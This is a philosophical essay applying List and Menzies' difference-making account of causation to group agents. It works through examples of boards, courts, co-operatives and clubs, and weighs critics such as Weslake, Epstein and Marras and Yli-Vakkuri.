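Suppose a firm's board of seven directors resolves, by five votes to two, to sell one of the firm's divisions, and the sale goes through. Let M be the board's resolving to sell, which we can treat as the firm's intention. Let N be the exact pattern of votes, meaning which five directors voted in favour and which two against. Let B be the sale. N realizes M because, under majority rule, any board with that pattern of votes has resolved to sell. We assume that the officers carry out any resolution the board passes, that they would not sell without one, and that the buyer doesn't care how the directors voted.

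To apply the two conditionals, we need a measure of similarity. A simple one is the number of directors who would have voted differently, with everything else as similar as possible.

| Votes changed | Possible patterns | Patterns in which the board still resolves to sell | Patterns in which it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 2 | 21 | 11 | 10 |

The closest worlds without N are the seven in which one director votes differently. The motion passes four to three if one of the five supporters changes sides, and six to one if one of the two opponents does. The firm sells the division in all seven, so the exact pattern of votes fails the negative conditional and is not a difference-making cause of the sale.

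We have to change at least two votes to reach a world without M. Of the 21 ways to change two votes, ten turn two supporters into opponents, so the motion fails by four to three and the firm keeps the division. M therefore satisfies the negative conditional, and it also satisfies the positive one because the sale follows every resolution. So the firm's intention caused the sale, and the exact votes did not, although they were sufficient for it.

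The result is the same however many worlds we put in the innermost sphere. Suppose voting patterns one or two votes away count as being as close as the actual one. The sale still happens in every closest world with a resolution, in none of the closest worlds without one, and in some of the closest worlds with a different pattern.

But the assumptions about the officers are essential. If the firm's bank would have forced it to sell the division even without the resolution, M would fail the negative conditional. Many people would still say that the resolution caused the sale, because the bank never had to act. List and Menzies set aside cases with such a backup cause, and cases of overdetermination, as needing a more complicated account. They also consider only deterministic causes and properties that are simply present or absent.

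### When the realizer is a cause as well

One might try to repair the exclusion principle by replacing "sufficient" with "difference-making". It would then hold that a property and its realizer are never both difference-making causes of the same effect. List and Menzies prove that this revised principle is true of some systems and false of others. Their compatibility result is that M and N both cause B if and only if three conditions hold:

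1. B is present in all the closest M-worlds.
2. B is absent in all the closest not-M-worlds.
3. B is absent in all the closest not-N-worlds that are M-worlds.

The first two conditions are the conditionals for M. The third covers cases where the higher-level property would still have been present but with a different realizer. Our board does not meet this third condition, because the sale would still happen if a different majority passed the resolution.

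In another version of the story, the board votes seven to nil, and the buyer, fearing a later dispute, has privately decided to withdraw if even one director objects. A simple majority is still enough for a resolution. The closest worlds without this pattern of votes are the seven in which one director dissents. The board still resolves to sell in all of them, by six votes to one, but the buyer withdraws and there is no sale, so the third condition holds. To reach a world with no resolution, we have to change four votes, and the firm does not sell there either, so the second condition holds. If the innermost sphere contains only worlds with the actual votes, the first condition also holds. The resolution and the unanimous vote are then both difference-making causes of the sale.

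The resolution may not meet the first condition in this version of the story. If we count a world with one dissenter as at least as similar to ours as a world with none, some of the closest worlds with a resolution have no sale. The resolution then fails the positive conditional, while the unanimous vote still passes both. List and Menzies call this upward exclusion, because the lower-level cause excludes the higher-level one. Kim thought this must always happen. It also happens with the pigeon that pecks only at crimson, where the precise shade is a cause and the redness is not.

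### Downward exclusion

Downward exclusion is the opposite case, in which M is a difference-making cause and N is not. The three-step proof starts by assuming that N realizes M, that both are actually present, and that M is a difference-making cause of B.

1. The actual world is in the innermost sphere, so the closest N-worlds and the closest M-worlds are all in that sphere. Every N-world is an M-world, so the closest N-worlds are among the closest M-worlds. B is present in all of the latter, and therefore in all of the former. N passes the positive conditional.
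2. Now take the closest not-N-worlds. Some of these may be not-M-worlds. Every not-M-world is also a not-N-world, so as we expand outwards we cannot reach a not-M-world before we reach a not-N-world. Any not-M-world among the closest not-N-worlds must therefore also be among the closest not-M-worlds, and B is absent there because M passes the negative conditional.
3. That leaves the closest not-N-worlds that are M-worlds. If B is absent in all of them, N passes the negative conditional and is a cause too. If B is present in even one, N fails it, and M is a cause without N.

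The relation between M and B is called realization-sensitive in the first case in step 3 and realization-insensitive in the second. So if a higher-level property is a difference-making cause, it excludes its realizer exactly when the relation is realization-insensitive.

The sale after the five-to-two vote is a clear example because it survives all seven of the smallest changes in the votes, but the definition requires it to survive only one. Suppose the cautious buyer would tolerate dissent from one particular director, who objects to everything, but from nobody else. After a unanimous vote, the sale then survives one of the seven smallest changes and falls through under the other six. If the innermost sphere contains only worlds with the actual votes, the resolution still satisfies both conditionals, the exact votes fail the negative one, and we have downward exclusion. So "realization-insensitive"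 can describe an effect that most small changes in the realizer would have prevented, and showing that a group's behaviour is realization-insensitive is not enough to show that it is stable.

The definition of a realization-sensitive relation has a similar quirk. Suppose that the board votes four to three, and that the three opponents are so firmly opposed that none of them votes in favour in any similar world. In all the closest worlds with a different voting pattern, one of the four supporters has defected and the motion has failed, so there is no resolution. The third condition of the compatibility result therefore holds trivially, and both M and N are causes. The relation counts as realization-sensitive even though we have considered no case in which a different majority passed the resolution.

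Whether downward exclusion holds also depends on how much detail we include in N. So far N has been a pattern of votes, but it could also include who cast them. In the story with the buyer who insists on unanimity, someone else might have held one of the seats and also voted to sell. If that possibility is among the closest, the sale would still happen despite the change in N, and downward exclusion returns, even though the sale still depends on every vote.

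List and Menzies call a higher-level cause causally autonomous when it excludes its realizer. *The Causal Autonomy of the Special Sciences* (Menzies and List 2010) compares this view with that of the British emergentists, who believed that sufficiently complex systems have causal powers that do not derive from their parts. Downward exclusion doesn't require such powers. The directors' votes still determine whether the board has resolved to sell, and together with the conduct of the officers and the buyer they are still enough for the sale.

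### Why expect causes to be insensitive?

In the pigeon and monkey examples, we assumed that if the target had not been crimson, it would have been another shade of red, and that if the monkey's neurons had not fired in exactly that sequence, they would have fired in another that realized the same intention. List and Menzies admit that they first made these assumptions without defending them. They later defend them by saying that people usually expect a cause to bring about its effect in a range of circumstances, not only in the exact ones that occurred.

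Two cases from Lewis illustrate this. In the first, someone fires a large bullet at a person at point-blank range. The victim would have died even if the circumstances had been different in many ways, and nobody hesitates to say that the shot caused the death. In the second, Lewis writes a strong letter of recommendation that gets a candidate a job. A rival who would otherwise have got it takes a job in a distant city, where she meets her husband. Many years later, one of their descendants dies. Without the letter, that descendant would never have existed, so the death depends on the letter. But few people would say that the letter caused the death, and Woodward's explanation is that the connection is too delicate. For example, if the rival had left a party a little earlier, she would not have met her husband.

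How much variation a causal relation must hold under depends on the subject. Woodward observes that economists sometimes want a basic causal relation to hold when people's information or relative costs change, and geneticists usually want one to hold when the environment changes. List and Menzies suggest that in the special sciences, which include psychology and the social sciences, we typically want higher-level causal relations to hold when the realizer changes. If so, most higher-level relations that we are willing to call causal will satisfy the conditions for downward exclusion.

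This claim is about when people are willing to use the word "cause", and it leaves open how often group attitudes meet the standard. A convention about the word cannot make the buyer indifferent to a dissenting vote. List and Menzies accept that the causal structure of any particular system is an empirical matter, so defending group-level causes requires case-by-case evidence of what would have happened under other realizers. It also requires a reason for treating those other realizers as close, and some critics dispute that they are.

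### List's application to groups

List and Menzies wrote mainly about minds and brains. List (2023), in *Do group agents have free will?*, applies the same test to corporations, courts and states. He asks whether they control their own actions, which he takes to require that a group's intention be the difference-making cause of what it does. In their 2011 book, he and Pettit answered the exclusion argument differently, by distinguishing a higher-level cause that "programs" for an effect from the lower-level causes that implement it. List still thinks this reply works on its own terms but now prefers the one based on difference-making.

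He argues for three reasons that a group's intention typically satisfies both conditionals, while its members' attitudes need not. The first is multiple realizability. Different sets of individual attitudes can give rise to the same intention, so the group's action varies more systematically with the intention than with any one set, as with the board that voted five to two. But multiple realizability alone is not enough, because the intention of the board with the cautious buyer is also multiply realizable, and there the exact votes are a cause. The other realizers must also be close, and the action must follow from at least some of them.

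The second reason is that a single member's vote is often not pivotal. When the motion passed by five to two, no director's vote made a difference to the sale, because the motion would still have passed if any one director had voted differently. List makes an exception for very close results, such as a majority of one. If the vote was four to three, and the innermost sphere contains only worlds with the actual votes, each supporter's vote satisfies both conditionals and is a difference-making cause of the sale. The exact pattern of all seven votes is still not a cause if any one of the three opponents could have changed sides as easily as a supporter, because the motion would then have passed by five to two and the firm would still have sold the division.

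The third reason is that a group can act on a judgment that none of its members shares. List uses a version of Pettit's workplace safety case, in which a board's votes on three premises commit it to installing a safety device that every member opposes. No member's view about the device can then explain why the firm installs it, but individual attitudes can still make a difference. If the board has three members, each premise has exactly two supporters. Had either of them voted against it, the premise would have failed and the firm would not have installed the device. So, on the same assumption about the innermost sphere, each of the six votes for the premises makes a difference, even though no one's opinion about the conclusion does.

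These individual causes do not prevent the group's intention from being a cause too. Downward exclusion doesn't rule out one director's vote as a cause, because it applies to realizers, which are sufficient for the group's attitude, and one vote is not sufficient for a resolution. List also accepts that in special cases the full set of individual attitudes is a difference-making cause alongside the group's intention. He says the group controls its action only if its intention is a difference-making cause, whether or not the members' attitudes are causes too. A defender of group-level causes therefore needs only the group's intention to pass both conditionals, not downward exclusion. The intention passes both even when the buyer insists on unanimity, provided that worlds with a dissenting director are not in the innermost sphere.

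### When to explain at the social level

List and Spiekermann use the same idea to decide when political scientists should explain something by citing states or institutions and when they should cite individuals. An explanation at the social level is called for when three conditions hold together:

1. We can describe the system at both an individual and a social level.
2. Its social properties are multiply realizable by individual ones.
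3. The causal relations between its social properties are "microrealization-robust", which is their term for realization-insensitive.

Almost any organisation meets the first two conditions, so whether its attitude is a cause usually depends on the third. The sale after the five-to-two vote meets the third condition, but the sale to the cautious buyer does not, because a single dissenting vote would have prevented it. An explanation of that sale that cited only the board's resolution would leave this out.

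One of their examples is the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit, which ended without a binding treaty. We could explain the failure by what particular leaders and negotiators did, or by the conflicting interests of the states they represented. On the test above, the choice depends on whether the talks would still have failed if the states had had the same interests but sent other people, or if the same people had negotiated differently. If the talks would have failed anyway, the states' interests are the better explanation, and the details of who said what to whom are too specific. If a more skilful chair or a better-timed concession would have produced a treaty, the explanation has to mention individuals.

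The comparison works only if the states' interests stay fixed while the people change. A different head of government might have brought different priorities to Copenhagen, which would have changed the state's goals. If this had led to a treaty, it would not show that the failure depended on how the original interests were realized, because the interests themselves would have changed.

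## If a group's attitude outlasts its members, does it follow that the attitude causes what the group does?

An attitude that outlasts a group's members does not necessarily cause what the group does. Its persistence shows that the attitude doesn't depend on those particular members, but not that the group's conduct depends on the attitude. A court's judgment, for example, can stand for decades after the judges retire, whether or not it affects anyone. To find out whether an attitude is a cause, we need to know what the group does when its members change but its attitude stays the same, and what it does when its attitude changes but its members stay the same.

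### A resolution that guides nobody

Suppose a housing co-operative voted in 1998 to buy its heating oil from local firms. Under its rules, a resolution stands until a later meeting withdraws it, and no meeting has done so. Everyone who voted has since moved away. The current treasurer has never opened the minute book and orders each autumn from whichever firm is cheapest, usually a national one. The resolution has outlasted the members who passed it, but it does not influence where the oil comes from.

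In the notation used for the board, let M be the resolution, N the actual members with their opinions and habits, and B the co-operative's buying locally. The resolution persists if M would still be in place without N, and its effect persists if the co-operative would still buy locally in situations with M but without N. B does not appear in the claim that the resolution persists, so that claim cannot entail that the effect persists. Realization-insensitivity, which List and Menzies need for downward exclusion, is a claim that the effect persists.

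Someone who, like List, defines attitudes by their function could object that a resolution nobody follows isn't an attitude. That seems right, but it makes persistence harder to establish. Finding the resolution in the minute book isn't enough, because we also have to show that it still affects what the treasurer does, which is most of what was in dispute.

A group can also have a genuine goal that plays no part in a particular action. Suppose the treasurer knows about the resolution and normally follows it, but in January snow closes the main road and only the local firm's lorry can get through. The co-operative intends to buy locally and does, but it would have bought locally whatever it intended.

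An attitude also does not have to be durable to be a cause. When the firm's board voted four to three to sell a division, replacing one supporter with an opponent would have removed its intention to sell, but that intention still made a difference to the sale.

### Keeping the members and changing the attitude

In the snowstorm, the resolution fails the negative half of difference-making, because the effect would have occurred without it. Replacing members can't reveal this, since the attitude stays in place throughout. To test whether the effect depends on the attitude, we have to remove the attitude while keeping the members.

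The table compares four versions of the co-operative. In each, the cheapest firm is a national one, and the resolution remains in effect when a new treasurer takes over.

| Version | New treasurer, resolution kept | Same treasurer, resolution repealed | Is the resolution a difference-making cause of buying locally? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any treasurer would follow the resolution | Buys locally | Buys from the national firm | Yes |
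| Only the present treasurer would follow it | Buys from the national firm | Buys from the national firm | Yes, unless the closest alternatives include other treasurers |
| No treasurer would follow it | Buys from the national firm | Buys from the national firm | No |
| Only a local firm can deliver | Buys locally | Buys locally | No |

An observer who only watched treasurers change could not tell the first version from the last, because in both versions the resolution and the local orders survive every change. Repealing the resolution would distinguish the two, since the orders would stop in one version and continue in the other.

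A repeal can also mislead, because what happens afterward is evidence about what sustains the practice now and may reveal little about what started it. The treasurer may keep ordering from the same local firm out of habit, and the habit may have begun with the resolution. In that case the resolution is no longer a cause at the time the orders are placed, but it was an earlier link in the chain that led to them.

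A group's attitude also cannot change while every individual fact stays the same, because the attitude supervenes on those facts. At most, we can keep the same people and change as little about them as possible. The court of three judges is an unusually clean example. In a dilemma profile, switching from the premise-based to the conclusion-based procedure overturns a finding of liability, although no judge changes their mind about the case. If the defendant would pay damages under the first procedure but not the second, the judges' opinions about the case cannot explain the difference, because they are the same under both. If the defendant's insurer has agreed to pay whatever the court finds, the finding makes no difference to the payment.

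This test works only where the two procedures give different results. An individualist can also point out that individuals switched the procedure. The example therefore separates the court's judgment from the judges' opinions about the case, but not from everything the judges think and do.

### The rescuers on the beach

Pettit distinguishes two ways a group's pursuit of a goal can be robust. It is internally robust if it would continue with a different realizer, such as other members or the same members holding other opinions. It is situationally robust if it would continue in different circumstances, with the group adjusting its behaviour to suit them.

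Situational robustness is part of what makes something an agent. In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit contrasts a sunflower, which turns to follow the sun, with a simple robot that sets fallen objects upright on a table. The robot has only one goal, but it can pursue that goal whether the object is a cup or a bottle, near or far, and lying in any direction. The sunflower has none of this flexibility, and Pettit thinks it would be implausible to call it an agent.

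He then describes some people on a beach who see a child in danger in the water. Each wants to save the child, none can or will do it alone, and the obvious plan is to form a human chain. They do so and rescue the child. They have acted together, but Pettit denies that they are a group agent. If there had been a life raft on the beach, or if the same people had been out hiking and had found the child on a crumbling cliff edge, we could not work out what the group would have done from how it is organised. We could only work out what plan such helpful individuals would probably have come up with. A firm or a church, by contrast, has procedures for making plans in new situations.

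The rescuers lack internal robustness for a similar reason. They have no way to replace someone who leaves the chain or to settle a disagreement about whether to go further out. With different people on the beach, the outcome would have depended on how brave and kind they were.

The rescue might still have happened with a different set of rescuers. Pettit assumes that enough others will join anyone who starts the chain, so if one rescuer had stayed at home, another bystander might well have stepped in. An outcome can therefore stay the same when people are replaced, even when there is no group agent whose goal could explain it.

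Some groups are robust to changes in membership but not to changes in circumstances, and others are the reverse. A rota of volunteers who wind a church clock every Sunday may run for fifty years while its members keep changing, but it has no procedure for deciding what to do if the clock breaks. Three friends on a climbing expedition may cope with bad weather, lost equipment and a blocked route, but give up as soon as one of them has to go home.

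Situational robustness can provide evidence that a goal, rather than just a habit, is guiding a group. If the co-operative's usual supplier closes and the treasurer looks for another local firm, the orders still serve the aim of buying locally. If the treasurer turns to the national firm, the co-operative may only have had a habit of ordering from one supplier. But the treasurer might also prefer local firms for personal reasons, so we would still need to know whether the treasurer would do the same without the resolution.

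### Turnover and supposed alternatives

The two conditionals that define a difference-making cause concern what would have happened if things had been different at the time, whereas turnover is a change that actually happens later. A group can therefore be robust without any turnover. Pettit notes that a group agent need not last long enough to revise its attitudes, as long as it would revise them appropriately in a range of possible situations. Suppose a disciplinary panel of five people meets for one afternoon, reaches a decision and disbands without ever replacing a member. It may still be true that five other people following the same procedure would have reached the same decision, and that the college would have acted on it in the same way.

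Even after a long history of turnover, it can be unclear what a group would have done with other members. Suppose a board sells a warehouse in March, two directors leave in June, and the new board sells another warehouse in September. The September sale is a separate event, so it is evidence of what other members would have done in March only if the September board resembles the board that might have sat then and nothing else relevant has changed. If property prices doubled over the summer, almost any board might have sold in September.

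Much also depends on whether the newcomers bring different opinions, as when a judge is replaced. It also matters why the old members left. We learn more when two directors retire at a fixed age than when two resign because they oppose the sale, since the resignations remove the people who might have stopped it. This is why laboratory studies that replace members on a fixed schedule, and studies of leaders who die in office, are especially useful.

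Slow turnover creates a further problem. Suppose a committee of six replaces two members every year. After three years none of the original members is left, but at every meeting at least four of the six have served for a year or more and can teach the newcomers how the committee does things. If the committee keeps its policy for thirty years, that is good evidence about what happens when a minority is replaced, but much weaker evidence about what six complete strangers would have done.

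So turnover is good evidence for the supposed alternatives when people leave for unrelated reasons, the newcomers hold different opinions, the surroundings stay much the same, and we can check separately whether the group still has the attitude and whether it still acts on it. Even then, it bears only on the positive half of difference-making. For the negative half, we need cases in which a group drops a goal but keeps its members. Changes of government are usually poor evidence because new ministers tend to arrive with new policies, so it is hard to tell whether the ministers or the policies changed what the state does.

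### What makes it the same group?

An attitude can outlast a group's members only if the group does too. If the co-operative became a new group whenever someone moved out, no single attitude would persist, only a series of groups with similar attitudes.

One popular answer compares groups to material objects. A lump of clay constitutes a statue but is not identical to it, since a restorer can replace a damaged piece of clay and still have the same statue. On the constitution view, members constitute a group in a similar way. Fine (2020) holds that essentially the same explanation accounts for how a group can change its members and how a material thing can change what it is made of. The same goes for how two groups can have exactly the same members.

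Philosophers still disagree about whether members are parts of their group. *Constituted Group Agents* (2026) argues against explaining membership in terms of parts, because parthood is transitive. A judge's hand is part of the judge, so if the judge were part of the court, the hand would be part of the court too.

The comparison with statues makes it plausible that a group can survive a change of members, but it doesn't show which changes a given group survives. Epstein (2017), in *What are social groups?*, argues that there is no general answer, because different kinds of group have different conditions for forming, continuing, and having particular people as members. One of his examples is the elected faculty committees at Tufts University. People make up such a committee only if they went through the prescribed process and belong to an unbroken series of memberships going back to its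 founding. The act that founded the committee distinguishes it from other committees, so it can remain the same committee even if all its members and its functions change.

Other groups are much less durable. On Epstein's account, a group of street musicians ends when they stop playing for more than a few minutes, so musicians who perform on a corner on Monday and come back on Tuesday have formed a new group. Still other groups have their members essentially, so replacing any member produces a different group.

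Epstein counts something as a social group only if people alone constitute it. He therefore excludes corporations and universities, so his account applies more directly to a firm's board than to the firm itself.

A rival approach identifies an organised group by its structure. Epstein attributes to Katherine Ritchie the view that two such groups are the same if they have the same structure, with the same people in the same roles, at every time and in every possible situation. He objects that this puts no limit on how much a group's structure could change from one moment to the next. Lasagni (2024), in *Social Groups and the Problem of Persistence through Change*, tries to supply this limit by adding an account of the social facts that ground the structure. She proposes that these facts determine how far the structure can change while the group remains the same.

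None of these accounts settles whether a group's attitude causes anything. On Epstein's account, a faculty committee can remain the same committee while its members, opinions and influence all change. Conversely, suppose the faculty disbands a committee on Friday and founds another on Monday with the same members, rules and policy. The new committee is a different group, but its policy may affect the college exactly as the old committee's did. We need an account of group identity much more to say that one group's attitude has outlasted its members than to find out whether such attitudes affect what groups do.

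### Four other explanations of a persistent goal

Suppose a group has kept the same goal and acted on it in the same way while its members changed. The group's own organisation may have preserved the goal, and the goal may have produced the behaviour, but there are at least four other explanations.

1. Something outside the group causes both the goal and the behaviour.
2. Whoever chooses new members chooses people who already share the goal.
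3. Almost anyone who joined would have had the goal anyway.
4. One member or document stays in place while everything else changes.

A swimming club illustrates the common outside cause. For twenty years, through several complete changes of committee, it has had a rule that children must wear caps, and the children have worn them. But the company that owns the pool refuses entry to anyone without a cap, and each new committee keeps the rule because of that policy. To test whether the club's rule makes a difference, we should imagine the club repealing it while the company keeps its policy. The children would still wear caps, so the club's rule makes no difference. We should not assume that the company must have relaxed its policy before the club repealed the rule, because then we would be changing the outside cause as well as the rule.

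The faculty may be selecting like-minded replacements for members who leave the Tufts committees. Only a fraction of the members leave each year, and the faculty nominates and elects their successors. Suppose one of these committees opposes online examinations for twenty years. The committee may have a strong culture that wins over newcomers, or the faculty may keep electing opponents. We could tell these explanations apart if the college filled some of the places by lottery.

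In the court of three judges, a finding of liability under the premise-based procedure survived 56 per cent of the time when the successor's opinions were random. It survives every time if the successor always accepts both p and q, because each claim still has at least one supporter after any one judge leaves, and the newcomer provides the second. The choice of successor can therefore guarantee that the finding survives, without any change in the voting rule or in how anyone responds to the court's findings.

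But selection explains only why the goal lasts. The committee's opposition may still keep online examinations out of the college, whatever the reason its members agree. The goal may even cause the selection, as when a firm that wants to expand abroad hires managers who favour doing so. Selection is then one way the group maintains its goal, and no longer a rival explanation.

Members may also agree without anyone choosing them for their views. The parents' association of a school on a busy road wants a safer crossing. Its members leave when their children do, and the new ones want a crossing too, because they walk along the same road with small children. The association could be badly organised and still have this goal every year. Similarly, a substitute for any of the people on the beach would probably have wanted to save the child.

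Whether the association's goal has effects of its own depends on what the parents would do without it. If they would write the same letters to the council individually, the association's goal has no effect on the letters. If they run a patrol at the crossing every morning, they probably need the association to draw up a rota, and the patrol would stop if the association gave up its goal, even if every parent still wanted a safe crossing. Suppose the association has also always raised money for a school in another country. If new parents who had never heard of the school, and had no reason of their own to support it, keep up the donations, it is less likely that they do so because they already shared the goal when they joined.

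The simplest case is a group with a dominant member. A restaurant has replaced all its cooks and waiters several times in thirty years but still refuses to take bookings. The founder still owns it and dislikes bookings. Replacing the staff doesn't show what would happen without the founder. As with Hobbes's spokesperson, the policy's stability depends on one person's opinion.

A document can keep a group's behavior stable as its members change. Suppose a village charity's founding deed requires it to support the families of drowned fishermen. The whole board has been replaced many times, but each new trustee reads and follows the deed. The deed, rather than any attitude of the charity, might explain the payments. Or the deed might be part of what gives the charity its goal.

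In *Why group mental states are not exhaustively determined by member states*, Epstein (2022) defends a view of group attitudes that allows for this. He argues that for most real groups, the members' attitudes do not fully determine the group's. One of his arguments begins with the claim that a group's actions depend partly on outside facts, including material ones. A group's attitudes could not serve their function if they were out of line with its actions, so the attitudes must depend on such facts too. Epstein accepts that a critic might reject the assumption that attitudes should be understood by their function, but it would be awkward for List to do so because he defines attitudes that way.

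Epstein also compares a group's attitude to the Barnes Collection. Albert Barnes created the collection by gathering about 4,000 objects, none of which owes its existence to him. Similarly, a group's attitude might depend on something that plays no role in any member's attitude. Epstein admits that the analogy is imperfect. In the charity's case, moreover, the trustees know what the deed says, so some of its influence does pass through their attitudes.

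Epstein is more doubtful about treating documents as literal parts of a group's mind. Deborah Tollefsen has defended group minds by appealing to Andy Clark and David Chalmers's example of Otto, who uses a notebook as other people use memory. A charity's minute book might play a similar role. Epstein replies that something made up of both people and notebooks is a hybrid, and that it would be no surprise if a hybrid's attitudes depended on more than people. He means his claim about outside facts to hold even for groups made up only of people.

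If Epstein is right, the realizer of the charity's goal includes more than its trustees and their opinions. Replacing all the trustees then changes only part of the realizer, and the part left in place may matter most. A better test would also vary the deed. Suppose the new trustees received a deed that named the families of injured miners. If they paid the miners' families, the deed would largely determine whom they paid. If they kept paying the fishermen's families because the village expected it, the goal would not depend on the wording of the deed, and we would have to ask whether the village's expectations were sustaining both the goal and the payments.

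## Does the reply depend on which alternative situations count as close?

When the board voted five to two to sell a division, the firm's intention excluded the exact votes as a cause because the motion would still have passed if any one director had voted differently. We treated those situations as the closest ones, and a different choice might have given a different verdict. List and Menzies follow Woodward in letting the measure of closeness vary with the context and the academic discipline, and they add only a few formal conditions. An individualist might therefore hope to pick a measure on which individuals are the causes.

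### Choosing a different ordering

The exact votes are a cause only if the firm keeps the division in all the closest situations where the votes are different. This condition is sometimes met. Suppose a single representative of the main shareholder casts all five votes in favour, and the two opponents would never change their minds. The votes could then have been different only if the representative had opposed the sale, and the motion would have failed by seven to nil. In this case, the exact votes and the resolution are both difference-making causes.

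If the five supporters decided separately, nothing about the board supports this verdict. The motion fails only if at least two supporters change sides, so the individualist would have to say that a situation in which two or more people change their votes is closer to ours than any in which only one does. Such a measure of closeness seems useful only for reaching this verdict.

In an intermediate case, the five supporters cast their own votes, but all of them follow the same banker's advice. We should imagine one director voting differently while the banker's advice stays the same, and then the motion still passes. We should not infer that the banker must have advised against the sale, and that the other four would therefore have voted against it too. List and Menzies ban this kind of reasoning, which goes back from an effect to its cause and then forward to another effect. Without the ban,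 a falling barometer would count as a cause of the storm that follows it, because if the barometer had not fallen, the air pressure would not have dropped and the storm would not have come.

The choice of ordering is therefore constrained, but our purposes leave some room. Suppose the seven directors narrowly won their seats against a rival group who opposed the sale. A historian of the firm may reasonably treat a board made up of the rivals as the closest alternative. On that ordering, the fact that these seven held the seats and voted as they did is a cause of the sale. An economist who studies how firms respond to falling property prices has little interest in that election and will compare boards whose votes differ slightly. The firm's intention is a cause on both orderings, but whether the facts about individual directors are causes depends on which ordering we use.

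The verdict also depends on how we describe the effect. Suppose the firm sold the division with a guarantee that the staff would keep their jobs, because one director insisted on it. The resolution to sell does not by itself explain the guarantee. List and Menzies remark that a coarsely described effect is likely to have a coarsely described cause, while only lower-level detail can explain some effects. A defender of group causes could cite a more specific group attitude, the intention to sell with a guarantee, but would then have to test that attitude separately.

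Weslake, in *Difference-making, Closure, and Exclusion*, doubts that our causal judgments depend on closeness at all. In the story of the pigeon that pecks at red things, we aren't told how the target came to be crimson. The experimenter may have taken it from a box of red cards, so that it might easily have been scarlet. Or the box may have held only crimson and green cards, so that it would otherwise have been green. On List and Menzies's test, the crimson is a cause of the peck in the second version but not in the first. Weslake claims that we judge both versions the same way, and so cannot be relying on the test.

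One possible reply is that causal judgments use a special ordering, in which other shades of red are close whatever was in the box. Weslake thinks the test would then cover every relevant alternative, near or far, and that this gives the wrong result in other cases. Suppose a plant dies because nobody waters it. A moderate amount of water would have saved it, but a flood would also have killed it. If every relevant alternative has to reverse the outcome, the lack of water did not cause the death. Ordinary closeness would solve this problem, since anyone who had watered the plant would probably have used a moderate amount. List and Menzies therefore seem to need ordinary closeness for the plant and a different ordering for the pigeon.

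This objection weakens the case for downward exclusion more than the case for group causes. The redness satisfies both conditionals in both versions of the pigeon story, which differ only in whether the crimson does too.

### How many alternatives must the effect survive?

A causal relation counts as realization-insensitive if the effect survives in some of the closest situations where the cause has another realizer, even if very few. The court of three judges votes separately on negligence and duty of care. Suppose the defendant pays damages if and only if the court finds against them, and the closest alternatives to a profile of the judges' opinions are the nine in which one judge holds different opinions. In each of the 16 profiles that lead to a finding of liability, at least two of the nine alternatives preserve the finding, and so the damages. The judges' exact opinions are therefore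 never a difference-making cause of the payment. That seems odd in a dilemma profile, where seven of the nine changes would have spared the defendant.

A graded measure would avoid this. List and Menzies leave room for one, since they say in a note that we hesitate to recognise a higher-level cause unless it shows "a certain degree of realization-insensitivity". Woodward's account, which they summarise, is already graded. It starts with the claim that the effect would occur if the cause did. The wider the range of circumstances in which this claim holds, the more insensitive it is, ignoring any circumstances that are too improbable or far-fetched. Woodward treats the claim that the effect would not occur without the cause in the same way, and scores the whole causal claim by a weighted average of the two, with most of the weight on the first.

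A single score for groups would conflate how often the attitude survives a change in its realizer with how often the effect still follows when the attitude has survived. The table gives both figures for some of the earlier examples.

| Case | Closest alternatives that keep the attitude | Of these, alternatives that keep the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Board votes 5–2, buyer indifferent to the votes | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
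| Board votes 7–0, buyer tolerates dissent from one director only | 7 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| Court, all three judges accept both claims | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Court, dilemma profile | 2 of 9 | 2 of 2 |

The board with the cautious buyer has a secure resolution, but the sale depends on how the directors voted, so the uncertainty about the sale comes from the buyer. The court in the dilemma profile has a precarious finding, but the payment follows if the court makes that finding, so the uncertainty about the payment comes from the judges. Only the last column measures how dependable the attitude is as a cause.

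We also have to decide how far from the actual situation to look. After the five-to-two vote, the resolution survives all 7 ways of changing one vote (100 per cent), 11 of the 21 ways of changing two (52 per cent), and 25 of the 35 ways of changing three (71 per cent). The percentage rises between two and three changes because the resolution fails only if every changed vote is a supporter's, which is less likely with three. If some directors are more likely to change their minds than others, the alternatives should also have different weights. A graded measure therefore still depends on judgments about closeness, but we have to state those judgments to use it.

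A graded view also weakens downward exclusion. In the dilemma profile, the exact opinions satisfy the negative conditional in seven of the nine closest alternatives. On this view, they therefore make a considerable difference to the payment, and the court's finding makes a difference too.

### Causes at both levels

Some critics reach a similar result by rejecting the negative conditional as List and Menzies understand it. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri's *Causal and Explanatory Autonomy* returns to Woodward's interventionist theory of causation, on which List and Menzies drew. An intervention changes the suspected cause without disturbing anything else that might affect the outcome. Lawrence Shapiro's *Mental Manipulations and the Problem of Causal Exclusion* (2012) illustrates the idea with gumbo, a stew thickened with a cooked mixture of flour and fat. If we replace the mixture with cornflour,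 the gumbo still thickens, but this doesn't show that the mixture made no difference, because we have added another thickener. Similarly, to test whether a board's resolution mattered, we should not remove it in a way that also frightens off the buyer.

On Woodward's theory, one thing causes another if at least one intervention on the first would change the second. List and Menzies in effect require that all the closest interventions would change it. The difference matters for the board. If two supporters had voted against the sale, the motion would have failed and the firm would have kept the division. On Woodward's theory, that is enough to make the exact pattern of votes a cause of the sale.

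Marras and Yli-Vakkuri have a general argument that a higher-level cause never excludes its realizer. In the case of the board, it goes as follows:

1. Suppose the resolution causes the sale. Then some intervention that removes the resolution would prevent the sale.
2. Any such intervention has to replace the actual votes with a pattern that contains no majority.
3. The same intervention therefore changes the actual votes and prevents the sale.
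4. So the actual votes are a cause of the sale as well.

They conclude that Kim's mistake was the exclusion principle itself, and that List and Menzies should have dropped it in both directions. They think List and Menzies confuse what makes a good explanation with what makes something a cause. A list of the positions of all the molecules in a gas is a poor explanation of why its pressure is high, partly because nobody could use the list to change the pressure. But that doesn't mean the molecules have no effect on the pressure.

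Weslake also thinks that both levels are causes, and he has an account of why we prefer to cite the higher one. The claim that the firm sold the division because the board resolved to gives more information about how the outcome would have varied, since it implies that the firm would have kept the division without a resolution. It also applies to many other boards, and it would still have been true if one director had voted differently. The claim that the firm sold the division because of exactly these votes does worse in all three respects, so Weslake considers it a worse explanation, though still a true causal claim. He thinks people avoid it because it misleadingly suggests that other votes would have produced a different result.

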